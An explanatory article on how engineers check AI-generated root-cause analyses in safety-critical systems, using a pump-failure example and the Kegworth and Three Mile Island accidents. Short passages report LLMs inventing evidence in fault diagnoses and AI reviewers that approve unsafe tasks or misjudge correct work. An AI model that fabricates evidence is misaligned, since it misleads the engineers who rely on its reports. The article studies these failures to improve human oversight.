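# How engineers check AI-generated root-cause analyses in safety-critical systems

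## What an AI root-cause analysis is and what it means to validate one

Root-cause analysis (RCA) investigates why a failure happened, going far enough back that fixing the cause would prevent a repeat. Engineers use it where a failure can hurt people or stop an essential service, such as in power stations, railways, hospitals, chemical plants and the computer networks that control them. AI systems now do part of this work. Most of the new ones are built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can read records, call software tools and write a report. An AI diagnosis is the cause that such a system proposes, together with any evidence and reasoning it gives. Engineers validate the diagnosis by checking it against evidence.

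The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Root cause analysis (RCA)* (2015) treats RCA broadly, as any systematic process for finding the factors that contributed to an event of interest. It lists five steps: initiation, establishing facts, analysis, validation and presentation of results. An AI system that goes straight from alarm to finished report presents its results before they are validated, so the engineer sees the conclusion first and has to work back from it to the facts.

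### The words for what went wrong

When a bearing seizes in a pump that sends cooling water to a factory's compressor, the pump stops. The failure is the loss of the pump's function, which is to deliver water. The fault is the defect inside the pump, here the seized bearing. The symptoms are the signs that people and instruments detect, such as a low-flow alarm and a light showing that the motor has tripped. A fault can be present for weeks before any failure, and different faults can produce the same symptoms.

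The proximate cause is the event or fault that directly produced the failure. Here it was the seized bearing, which overloaded the motor and led a protective relay to cut the power. A contributing cause is a condition that made the failure possible, more likely or worse. A clogged line had kept grease from reaching the bearing, and the inspection that would have found the clog was two months late. The standby pump was also away for repair, so losing one pump meant losing all the cooling. If the maintenance crew replaces only the bearing, the clogged line will keep grease from the new one too. *Learning From NASA Mishaps*, a set of training slides, describes a common habit of identifying the part or person that failed, naming the immediate cause and stopping there, while the underlying causes go on producing similar mishaps.

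A rival cause is another cause that would also explain the observed signs. For example, a seized bearing and a faulty relay that cut the power to a healthy motor would trigger the same alarm and light in the control room. A discriminating test is an observation or trial whose result depends on which cause is correct. In this example, someone could lock off the power and try to turn the shaft by hand. The shaft would stick if the bearing had seized and turn freely if only the relay had misfired.

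### Restoring a safe state and preventing a repeat

In the first minutes, the operators need to either restore cooling water or stop the compressor. They can often reach a safe state without knowing the cause, so checking an AI diagnosis at this point mostly means checking whether the recommended action would still be safe if the diagnosis were wrong. Shutting down the compressor is safe whether the relay misfired or the bearing has seized, while restarting the pump does little harm in the first case but may wreck the motor in the second.

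Investigation comes afterwards. In NASA's training slides for mishap investigators, the interim response team goes in only once the scene is safe and is labelled "Not Emergency Response". Investigators also have much more time. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) reports that the mandated limit for an RCA in healthcare was 60 days in the UK and 45 in the United States. Investigators can cut the bearing open, read the maintenance file and interview the fitter, so they can fairly demand much more evidence for the cause they name. But they get worse feedback than the operators did. An operator who picks the wrong remedy usually finds out soon, because the water does not come back, while an investigator who names the wrong cause may not find out until the next failure, which could be a year away.

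Companies that sell AI diagnosis tend to use "root-cause analysis" (RCA) for both emergency diagnosis and the later search for underlying causes. Resolve AI, a vendor, says its automated RCA differs from older techniques such as the "five whys" (asking why of each successive answer) because they begin after an incident is over, while its product works during the incident. The older term for that work is emergency diagnosis. It may identify which change the on-call engineer should undo without explaining how a bad change got through. An engineer who receives a report headed "root cause" should therefore first establish which job it is supposed to do.

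### How an LLM-based system makes its report

Most of the public descriptions come from companies that sell these systems or have built one for their own use. They concern failures in web services, which are large sets of programs that call one another. The descriptions are reasonable evidence of how the systems are designed but poor evidence of how well they work. An analysis of a pump failure would follow much the same order of steps, using different records.

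According to Rootly's *Real-time telemetry and deploy correlation*, the company's product starts an analysis when an alert fires and searches two kinds of record. One is telemetry, which consists of measurements, logs (time-stamped messages from each program) and traces (the path of one request through many programs). The other is recent changes, such as new code and altered settings, which often cause outages. For the pump, the telemetry would be flow, motor current and bearing temperature, and the changes would be work orders and adjusted set-points.

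From this material the model forms a hypothesis, say that the bearing seized, and then queries for more data. It might retrieve two weeks of bearing temperatures, find a steady climb, and then look up the date of the last greasing. Each result is added to the model's input and affects its next query. Resolve AI describes this loop as forming hypotheses and testing them against the evidence. Finally, the model writes up a cause, the evidence for it and the next steps. Some systems give several candidate causes. InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026) describes a system at the software company Atlassian that produces a ranked list of hypotheses about where a failure began and how it spread.

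The procedure has two limits that a better model would not remove. First, the system can query only the records connected to it and cannot physically inspect the equipment, for example by turning a shaft. Second, the first hypothesis influences the later queries. If that hypothesis is a bearing fault, the model will request bearing data, and a rising temperature would support the hypothesis without ruling out a relay fault. A hypothesis described as "tested against the evidence" may have been tested in a way that could distinguish it from other explanations, or the model may only have searched for more supporting evidence. The engineer has to read the queries to find out which.

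A diagnostic aid is any machine that proposes the cause of a fault, and LLMs are a recent kind. In a rule-based aid, engineers write the links between symptoms and causes beforehand, such as "if flow is low and motor current is high, suspect the bearing." The aid can propose only the causes in its rules, but anyone can read the rule it applied. A statistical aid compares present measurements with past ones. Atlassian describes using this approach to detect slowdowns in its product Jira. For each customer and function, it takes the response time that 90% of requests stay under. It compares the day's figure with the median and spread of that customer's own history, and raises an alert when the two diverge. This detects and locates a problem but doesn't explain it, so Atlassian uses an AI tool for the explanation.

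Other statistical methods do try to identify causes. They build a graph of which measurements influence which, and treat a fault as an outside intervention on the graph. According to a 2026 survey cited by Augment Code, another vendor, these graphs are usually passed to a ranking algorithm, and true counterfactual analysis remains uncommon. Counterfactual analysis tests whether the failure would still have happened without the suspected cause, and calling something a "root cause" roughly implies that it would not have.

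An engineer can check a rule by reading it and a deviation by recomputing it. But an LLM's report is prose, and it may present a temperature taken from a log and a remark about how bearings generally fail in the same confident tone. The engineer has to open the log to see which statement came from it.

### Four ways a validation can end

The engineer can accept the diagnosis and let the repair go ahead. She can correct it, for example by changing the cause of the seized bearing from old age to the clogged line. She can reject it if the shaft turns freely. Or she can investigate further if nobody has tried turning the shaft yet and the records fit both causes. When the available evidence cannot separate two rival causes, investigating further is the only defensible choice, even though it can look like indecision.

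Researchers usually measure how well people validate a diagnosis by reducing the four outcomes to two and cross-tabulating them against whether the diagnosis was right.

| | Engineer accepts | Engineer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI diagnosis correct** | Sound acceptance: the repair addresses the real fault | False rejection: time goes on a search for a cause already in hand |
| **AI diagnosis wrong** | Missed error: the real fault stays in the machine | Catch: the search goes on |

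Correcting a wrong diagnosis counts as a catch, because the reviewer did not accept the original claim. A case under further investigation stays out of the table until the reviewer accepts or rejects the diagnosis. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI diagnoses that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects. The two rates need to be read together, because a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by rejecting every diagnosis or a false rejection rate of zero by accepting every one.

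Filling in the table also requires knowing which row each case belongs to. This is easy in an experiment, because the experimenter planted the wrong diagnosis. In practice, engineers may never find out which row is right, particularly if the crew replaced the relay and the bearing on the same night.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of fully examining the available information. A commission error is acting on a machine's recommendation when it is wrong, such as ordering the new bearing when the relay was at fault. The two often occur together, but neither implies the other. An engineer can examine every record, find that they all support replacing the bearing, and still be wrong to order it, which is a commission error with little automation bias. Approving a correct diagnosis without reading it is automation bias with no commission error, and it counts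 as a sound acceptance in the table.

### Whether there is a root cause to find

The table assumes that a diagnosis is either correct or wrong. A long-running dispute among accident researchers casts doubt on this, at least for failures bigger than a stopped pump.

*How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise by Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, argues that a single fault almost never gets through the defences of a hazardous system. These defences include backups, training, procedures and people who notice things. An accident requires several small faults to combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook therefore considers it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to one "root cause", and he puts the habit down to a social need to blame something specific. He adds that hindsight distorts the inquiry, because once people know the outcome, the events that led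 to it look more conspicuous than they were at the time.

Cook's argument is strong against single causes but weaker against RCA. If each contributor was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that accident, so an investigator has several places to act. Cook replies that acting on them gains little because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing and the identical accident was unlikely to recur anyway. He argues this from general principles and offers no data on how often accidents recur. His treatise also concerns well-defended systems. A pump with no standby is not well defended, and a single seized bearing can almost fully explain its failure.

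Peerally and colleagues make a milder case, from healthcare. They argue that the name "root cause analysis" is harmful because it implies a single cause, and that timelines and the five whys encourage a neat linear story. Teams working to a deadline inside their own organisation may also settle on "a cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the organisation feels unable to fix. Their example is a cataract operation in which the patient received the wrong lens. The RCA team found that two lenses had been in the room, that an assistant had brought the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol stressing the surgeon's own responsibility for selecting the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster. A year later, another patient there received a wrong lens, which the surgeon had selected.

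The case description shows nothing false in the first finding. The remedy blocked one way the error could happen, and the second error happened in another way, roughly as Cook would predict. One case cannot show how common this is. Peerally and colleagues still call RCA a promising approach, and want trained professional investigators to do it.

Investigators may also find the kind of cause they set out to look for. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight investigation manuals and concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), the same researchers interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from different fields. They found that many investigations stop at "preventable causes", the level at which a currently practical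 remedy exists. Interviews with 22 people cannot establish how many investigations do so, but they show that the stopping point can depend on what is fixable as well as on what happened.

A root-cause analysis has to stop somewhere, because each cause has earlier causes. A pump may have been inspected late because of a staffing decision, which followed from a budget, which depended on the price of the factory's product. *Event analysis and the problem of causality* (Rasmussen, 1991) argues that identifying causes after an accident therefore depends on a pragmatic stop-rule, a working decision about when to end the analysis. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) adds that the choice of rule is to some degree arbitrary and often rests on unstated assumptions.

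Engineers can therefore respond to Cook in practice by continuing to investigate, listing several contributing causes, and stating where the analysis stopped and why. If they write "We stopped at the clogged grease line because the maintenance records before March are missing," a colleague can challenge the decision to stop there, which "Root cause: clogged grease line" would hide.

An AI diagnosis needs that statement at least as much as a human one does. If investigators find what their manual tells them to look for, a system connected only to sensors and logs will presumably find only causes that show up in them. It can find the late inspection only if someone has also connected the maintenance file. A report that gives "the bearing seized" as the cause can be correct about the proximate cause and still fail as an RCA, so an engineer who signs it should record whether she has accepted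 a proximate cause or a root cause.

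## How much a human check can add in theory

An engineer's check helps only if the benefit of stopping wrong diagnoses outweighs the harm of stopping correct ones by mistake. Researchers studying control rooms and alarms worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, when the typical diagnostic aid was a rule-based expert system.

### The user of a machine expert

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods analysed a hypothetical computer consultant of that period, whose designers judge it by whether its solutions are usually correct. The user starts a session, the machine requests the data it needs, and then it offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, which the user accepts or overrides. Woods pointed out that this leaves the user to gather data for the machine and filter out its poor solutions. Designers worked on making data gathering easier and on getting users to accept the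 solutions, but they gave little help with the filtering.

An LLM that queries the records itself does most of the data gathering. This saves time, but an engineer who had to type in the flow and motor current at least saw those readings before seeing the diagnosis.

Woods's first concern was that users would have responsibility without authority. The user answers for the outcome and may in principle override the machine, but in practice she can only accept or reject what it offers. Woods expected some users to reject everything, finding reasons to call the machine unreliable, and others to accept everything because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Suppose an engineer overrules a diagnosis of a failing bearing and the bearing then seizes. She will be on record as having ignored a correct warning. If she accepts the diagnosis and the fault turns out to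 be in a relay, she can at least say that she followed the machine's advice. Woods contrasted this with referring a problem to a human specialist, who normally takes over both the authority and the responsibility.

He also doubted that users would keep the skill they need for filtering. People learn to diagnose through practice, and the machine now does the diagnosing. He asked how much expertise someone needs to recognise a wrong solution, and wrote that very little was known about this.

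Woods argued that if the engineer solves the problem herself and compares answers, she and the AI are redundant rather than diverse, a distinction he took from equipment reliability. Two identical electric pumps are redundant. The second helps if the first breaks down at random, but a power cut stops both. An electric pump and a diesel pump are diverse, because a power cut stops only the electric one. An engineer who reads the same temperature trend with the same rule of thumb as the AI is redundant in this sense. She will catch a slip in reading the trend but not a flaw in the rule.

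Woods preferred machines that give the user evidence and criticise the user's plan, for example by warning of side effects. He cited studies of people seeking advice from computer specialists. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts and announced a solution, often to a problem similar to the user's but not the same. An AI would make the same mistake if it recommended a new bearing when the grease line was clogged.

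This analysis is of an imagined system. It identifies ways a human check can fail, but Woods had no data on how often these failures occur.

### Telling right from wrong, and being ready to reject

In a footnote, Woods suggested describing the filtering with signal detection theory, which deals with how observers pick out signals from noise. The theory separates accuracy from bias. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that it applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together.

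Imagine that each report leaves the engineer with an impression of how doubtful it is. Wrong diagnoses tend to look more doubtful than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity is how far apart the groups lie in her impressions. Her criterion is the level of doubt at which she rejects. In the textbook version each group follows a bell curve of the same width, and sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

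sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. An engineer who rejects 55% of wrong diagnoses and 5% of correct ones has a sensitivity of about 1.8. If she becomes more suspicious without learning anything new, she might catch 82% of the wrong ones but also reject 20% of the correct ones. If she becomes more trusting, she might reject only 1% of the correct ones but catch only 29% of the wrong ones. Her ability to tell the two apart is the same in all three cases. To catch 80% of the wrong ones while rejecting only 5% of the correct ones, she would need a sensitivity of about 2.5, so she would need better evidence or more knowledge.

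Telling engineers to be more careful may therefore shift only their criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI models that oversee the work of other models. An overseer needs more capability if its sensitivity is low, and recalibration if its criterion is misplaced. In the paper's tests, a detailed claim to have verified everything made some AI overseers reject more correct work, although they were as good at detecting errors as before. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would react the same way.

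The best criterion depends on the costs of the two mistakes and on how common wrong diagnoses are. The standard rule is to reject when the evidence favours "wrong" over "correct" by more than this ratio:

(correct diagnoses ÷ wrong diagnoses) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

If a missed error is 100 times as harmful as a needless investigation and 10% of diagnoses are wrong, the ratio required for rejection is 0.09, so even slight doubt justifies rejecting a diagnosis. If 1% are wrong, the ratio is 0.99. A reviewer who follows the rule should therefore require evidence eleven times as strong before rejecting the better AI's diagnoses, so she will catch a smaller share of its errors.

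The machine also has a criterion, which designers usually set to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that this setting is not the best one for the machine and its operator together. They modelled the two as detectors watching "partially correlated noisy channels", with the operator confirming or dismissing each alarm. The joint result also depends on the operator's workload and way of checking. An alarm that goes off easily may suit an operator with time to look into each alert but overwhelm a busy one. Woods also concluded that even a sensitive machine loses much of its value as evidence if it is biased towards or against reporting certain events. An LLM would have this kind of bias if it always named a cause and never reported that the records were inconclusive.

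Robinson and Sorkin, also in 1985, modelled how an operator should use an automated aid's report. The operator applies one criterion when the aid reports a fault and another when it doesn't, and needs less evidence of her own to conclude that there is a fault when the aid has reported one. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people shift their criteria in the right direction but by less than they should, so they underuse the aid, which is the opposite of automation bias.

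Signal detection theory needs every case to be either signal or noise. A report that stops at the proximate cause fits neither group well. Parasuraman and colleagues developed a "fuzzy" version of the theory for such in-between cases. Anyone counting the wrong diagnoses that reviewers catch has to decide beforehand what a correct diagnosis must include.

### What the two rates do to 1,000 diagnoses

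Suppose an AI system diagnoses 1,000 pump failures and gets 100 of them wrong. The engineer who checks them has a catch rate of 55% and a false rejection rate of 5%. These figures are invented, and real ones can come only from experiments. She rejects 55 of the wrong diagnoses and 45 of the 900 correct ones, so 45 of her 100 rejections are mistakes. Of the 900 diagnoses she accepts, 45 are wrong, so her check cuts the error rate among diagnoses that go forward to repair from 10% to 5%.

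If a better AI system gets only 10 diagnoses wrong and her two rates stay the same, on average she catches 5.5 of the wrong ones and passes 4.5, so about 0.5% of what she accepts is wrong. She also rejects 49.5 of the 990 correct ones. About 90% of her rejections are now mistaken, because 5% of the correct diagnoses is far more than all the wrong ones combined.

What she does after a rejection therefore matters a great deal. Suppose there are only two possible causes, the bearing and the relay, so that rejecting one seems to prove the other. The table shows how many of 1,000 failures end up with the wrong cause recorded.

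| Wrong AI diagnoses | No human check | She concludes the opposite after rejecting | She runs a decisive test after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 45 |
| 10 | 10 | 54 | 4.5 |

If she concludes the opposite whenever she rejects a diagnosis, her check barely changes the weaker AI's results and makes the better one's more than five times worse. This is a simple example of a point Woods cites from Robinson and Sorkin, that a person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone. With these two rates, concluding the opposite helps only when more than one diagnosis in twelve is wrong. It does worse still when there are three or more possible causes, because she also has to pick the right one from those that remain.

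A rejection is much more useful as a reason to run a test that can distinguish between the possible causes. With the better AI, she runs 55 tests to find 5.5 errors, or ten tests per error. That is little work if the test is turning a shaft by hand, but a lot if it means dismantling the pump. Even if the test gives the wrong result one time in twenty, about 7 failures end up with the wrong cause, which is still better than 10.

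The assumption that her rates stay the same is doubtful, and the rule for the criterion already gives one reason. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives another, using a model of when checking is worthwhile. Its test used an AI reviewer that was told how often drafts contained errors. Checking every line took 27 minutes and an escaped error led to a loss of 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile when the error rate exceeded 4.5%. In almost every review the AI checked either everything or nothing, switching near that rate. The study covers one AI model and provides no direct evidence about people. But if engineers behaved the same way, they would stop checking when the error rate fell from 10% to 1%, and all 10 errors would pass.

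### When the engineer and the AI make the same mistake

Optimistic estimates of what a human and an AI can do together usually come from multiplying their failure rates. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, imagines a researcher who spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI that spots 70%. Both miss a hazard in 20% × 30% = 6% of cases, so together they spot 94%. With a tired researcher who spots only half, the pair still spots 85%. The multiplication is valid only if the two miss hazards independently. Radpour accepts that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, and calls this the most dangerous situation. Radpour expects an AI in an advisory role mostly to avoid it, but does not measure whether it does.

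Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula that drops the assumption. If one party misses a share a of the problems, the other misses a share b, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

When r is 0, this gives Radpour's 6%. When r is 0.3, the pair misses 11.5%, nearly twice as much. If both parties miss exactly the same problems, the second one adds nothing. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring the covariance of the two parties' errors, which is the amount by which their joint error rate exceeds the product of their individual error rates.

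People who never communicate can still err on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood explains more generally, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, that whenever the chance of failure varies with conditions, a redundant system is less reliable than it would be if its components failed independently.

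For example, the catch rate of 55% could be an average if half the wrong diagnoses are easy to spot and an engineer catches 90% of those but only 20% of the hard half. Suppose a second engineer with the same catch rates reviews the same reports without speaking to her. Both miss 1% of the easy ones and 64% of the hard ones, or 32.5% overall, so the second engineer raises the catch rate to 67.5%. If their misses were independent across all the wrong diagnoses, both would miss only 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, and the combined catch rate would be about 80%.

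Cases that are hard for the engineer are probably hard for the AI too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example from breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI. If 80 of the 100 wrong diagnoses concern hard faults, the same engineer catches only 34 of them. A catch rate measured on an even mix of easy and hard planted errors would therefore be too high.

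A human check is weakened more when the engineer and the AI share a source of evidence than when they find the same cases difficult. Suppose the temperature sensor on a pump's bearing has drifted and reads 20 degrees too high. The AI reads the log and blames the bearing. The engineer opens the log, as she should, and finds the same reading quoted in the report. This confirms that the AI copied the number correctly, but gives her no new evidence that the bearing was hot.

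Suppose 40 of the 100 wrong diagnoses come from shared sensors like this one. They look to her just like correct diagnoses, so she rejects them at the same 5% rate and catches 2 of the 40. She still catches 55% of the other 60, or 33. Her overall catch rate falls from 55% to 35%, and 65 wrong diagnoses pass instead of 45. Even if she caught all of the other 60, 38 wrong diagnoses would still pass.

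Reliability engineers call the share of failures that come from a common cause the beta factor, and Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to auditing. In their model, adding reviewers who share a weakness reduces misses only to a certain level. They focus mainly on AI auditors that run on the same model as the system they audit, and their numerical results depend on assumed values. A human reviewer doesn't share the AI's model, but any checker who reads the same records through the same connection is exposed to that connection's faults. In one of their examples, software had cut off web records at a size limit. Such records would pass any test for tampering, even though they cover only part of what they seem to cover.

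*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports a test in which three AI reviewers voted on 450 unsafe tasks, with two votes enough for approval. When the reviewers shared one faulty observation, the share of wrong approvals rose from 0.4% to 99.6%.

Rereading the same log cannot solve the problem. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes re-checking a source from obtaining a new one, and cites a proof that someone who sees only reports cannot tell independent agreement from copies of one original. For the pump, a new source could be a portable thermometer or a hand on the shaft. The engineer also has to check some diagnoses that look sound against the new source, because if she tests only those she has rejected, she will almost never test the ones that rest on a bad sensor.

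### Skills that nobody practises

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process-plant operators who watch automatic controls and, when something goes wrong, have to diagnose the fault to take over. She argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators who mostly watch do neither. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

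The same could happen with AI diagnosis. An engineer who spent fifteen years finding pump faults herself can compare a report with what she remembers, but a recruit who has only ever approved reports would be deciding which diagnoses to accept without ever having had to find such faults herself.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the job of monitoring a computer. A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the computer's steps in real time, so she can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company automated because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why her judgement should override the computer's. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The objection is strong for emergency diagnosis but weaker for a later investigation, where the engineer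 has weeks to check the analysis. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. An AI may need thousands of log lines to identify a seized bearing as the cause, but an engineer can test that answer by trying to turn the shaft.

Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. In the running example, suppose the AI improves from 100 wrong diagnoses in 1,000 cases to 10, and the engineer's catch rate falls from 55% to 20% for lack of practice. She then misses 8 wrong diagnoses, compared with 4.5 at her old catch rate. Eight is still far fewer than the 45 she missed with the weaker AI, so the loss of skill does not cancel the gain. But her check now removes only 2 errors in 1,000 cases, and a company would be badly mistaken to count on it as a safety barrier.

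Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists similar conditions for human review of AI output. Reviewers should be able to do the task unaided, practise it regularly, and be tested with deliberately planted faults to track how many they catch. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. However, planted faults may also lead reviewers to reject more correct diagnoses. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, and signal detection theory predicts that reviewers who expect more errors will reject more readily.

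### A formal model of reviewing AI safety analysis

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) combines several of the worries about framing, deference and skill in one model. The model concerns hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a new product could hurt someone before it goes into use. Siddique's example is a robot that looks after elderly people at home. The reviewer's problem resembles the one in RCA, because the AI can leave a hazard off its list just as it can leave a rival cause out of its report.

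In the example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the AI goes first, four things reduce what the engineer adds:

- The AI's categories shape her search, so that only 80% of the possible hazards remain within her reach.
- Checking the AI's list takes up most of her effort and leaves 30% for finding what is not on it.
- She doubts herself when the AI did not find the same thing, and keeps only 70% of such findings.
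- Managers who have seen the AI finish in minutes cut her time to 60%.

Siddique multiplies the four figures, which leaves the engineer with about a tenth of their normal ability to find hazards. The engineer then finds roughly 9% of the hazards that the AI missed, so the final list contains 68% of all hazards, compared with the 85% the engineer would have found alone. The model gives 90% if the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps, 88% if they work separately and merge their lists, and 84% if the AI only does formatting and cross-referencing.

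Siddique states that the inputs are illustrative, not measured in safety engineering. The comparison is also uneven, because the 88% for separate work assumes three engineers while the AI-first figure assumes one. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84% for separate work, slightly less than the engineer finds alone. That is impossible, because separate work keeps everything that either the engineer or the AI finds. Siddique also says that AI-first review would match the engineer alone once the AI found 74% of the hazards, but the paper's formula and inputs put that threshold at about 84%. The exact ranking of the four arrangements therefore deserves little weight.

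The assumption that 30% of the effort finds 30% of the hazards also looks pessimistic. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught 48% of planted defects with three lookups, and nine were enough to catch them all. But the assumption makes little difference, because using 48% instead of 30% in Siddique's model raises the AI-first result only from 68% to 70%.

Much more depends on how much of her ability the engineer keeps after seeing the AI's answer. With the same starting figures, AI-first review breaks even if she still finds 57% of the hazards the AI missed, which means keeping about two thirds of her normal ability. Siddique assumes she keeps a tenth. Controlled studies could measure the real fraction by having engineers analyse comparable systems with and without the AI's list, and Siddique calls for such studies.

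## The questions that separate one cause from another

In Siddique's model, the engineer finds less because the AI's list steers her search. She can counter this by bringing her own questions to every report, so that the report's framing matters less. Ten questions cover most of what a causal claim can get wrong:

1. What exactly does the diagnosis claim?
2. Do the cited records exist, and do they match the report?
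3. What data did the AI lack?
4. Do the instruments show the real state of the equipment?
5. Did the cause come before the symptoms?
6. Is there a mechanism, and is it large enough to produce the effect?
7. Which rival causes predict the same signs, and which test would separate them?
8. Does the diagnosis explain what stayed normal?
9. Would removing the cause have prevented the failure?
10. Is it safe to act on the diagnosis if it is wrong?

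Software can withhold the sign-off until the engineer has answered each one, although a typed answer doesn't prove that she looked.

### The claim and the records behind it

In this invented example, a cooling pump trips at 02:14, meaning that its protection system stops the motor automatically. An AI system searches the plant's main log and attributes the trip to a failing bearing, citing high vibration just beforehand. It recommends a new bearing, which takes twelve hours to fit. There are two other obvious explanations. The strainer, a mesh basket that keeps debris out of the pump's inlet pipe, may have blocked and restricted its water supply, or a faulty relay may have cut the power to a working pump.

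"Bearing failure" is too vague to check. A pump starved of fluid vibrates, and vibration damages bearings, so the crew could find a damaged bearing and still have the wrong cause. The engineer therefore rewrites the diagnosis as a claim that evidence could disprove: the bearing was failing before 02:14, its failure made the pump vibrate, and the vibration tripped the motor.

Next she opens the vibration log herself and checks that it belongs to this pump and this night, and that the units are right. This is tedious but worthwhile, because *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) lists invented evidence among the reasoning failures found when LLMs diagnosed faults. Here the record is real, and it shows that vibration rose from its usual 3 millimetres per second to 9, past the trip limit of 8.

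People also act on diagnoses that no record supports. On 8 January 1989 a Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. They throttled back and then shut down the healthy right engine. The damaged left engine kept running until the final approach, when it lost power. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died. AI played no part in the accident. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) is the official account.

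When the commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer began to say "left" and then said "right". Nineteen seconds after the vibration began, the commander told him to throttle back the right engine. The first officer later could not remember what he had seen on the instruments. Trimble thought the commander had probably accepted the answer because he believed his colleague had seen something definite. If the commander had also asked which reading pointed to the right engine, both of them would have gone back to the instruments.

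### What the AI could not see

A report seldom mentions records its author never had. The engineer can find them by comparing the instruments on the plant drawing with the queries the AI made. Here the AI had only the main log, but a separate recorder beside the pump logs the inlet pressure. She reads it and finds that the pressure began to fall at 02:05, dropped from 1.2 bar to 0.3, and jumped back to 1.2 when the motor stopped.

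The missing evidence may be something a witness saw but did not report. At Kegworth, many passengers and three cabin attendants saw fire or sparks coming from the left engine. The commander then announced that he had shut down the right one, and nobody told him about the flames. Trimble suggested that passengers who noticed the mismatch may have taken it for a slip of the tongue. The three attendants said they had not heard him name the engine. The pilots could have got this evidence by asking the cabin crew what they had seen. The commander did ask the flight service manager about smoke in the cabin, but only after shutting the engine down.

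People near a pump may have noticed things they didn't write down. For example, the night operator could have heard it rattling like gravel, which is typical of a starved pump.

### Whether an instrument shows the real state

People often use an instrument that measures one thing to infer another. Such an inference contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which also did not involve AI. The *Report Of The President's Commission* examined why the operators misread the state of the plant.

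After some pumps stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened to relieve it, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The plant had added a control room light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the reactor's fuel overheated.

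For each reading that a diagnosis depends on, the engineer can ask what the sensor physically detects. A "pump running" lamp, for example, may show only that the switch feeding the motor has closed, so it could stay lit even if the shaft has snapped.

Her inlet pressure record needs the same check. A plugged gauge could have shown a false drop in pressure, but it would be unlikely to show the pressure returning to 1.2 bar as soon as the pump stopped, as this one did. A blocked strainer would cause that recovery, because it lowers the inlet pressure only while water is flowing through it.

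The opposite mistake is to ignore an instrument that works. At Kegworth, the left engine's vibration indicator went to the top of its scale within about two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes. Neither pilot appears to have noticed it. The commander seems to have known that older vibration monitors performed poorly, and his 737 training had not pointed out how much better the new ones were.

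### Order, mechanism and size

A cause has to come before its effects, so the engineer needs a reliable timeline. The inlet pressure started to fall at 02:05 and vibration started to rise at 02:11. But the two recorders have separate clocks, and a ten-minute error in either one could reverse the order. Both recorded the pump stopping, so she compares the times they give for that and finds that they agree to within a few seconds.

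A suspected cause must have a physical route to the effect and be big enough to produce it. Timing alone can't identify the cause, because many harmless things also happened before 02:14. If the inlet pressure drops too low, vapour bubbles form inside the pump and shake it as they collapse. The manufacturer's manual gives 0.5 bar as the minimum for this pump, and the pressure fell to 0.3 bar. If it had fallen only to 1.1 bar, it would have stayed above the minimum, and this mechanism could not explain the vibration.

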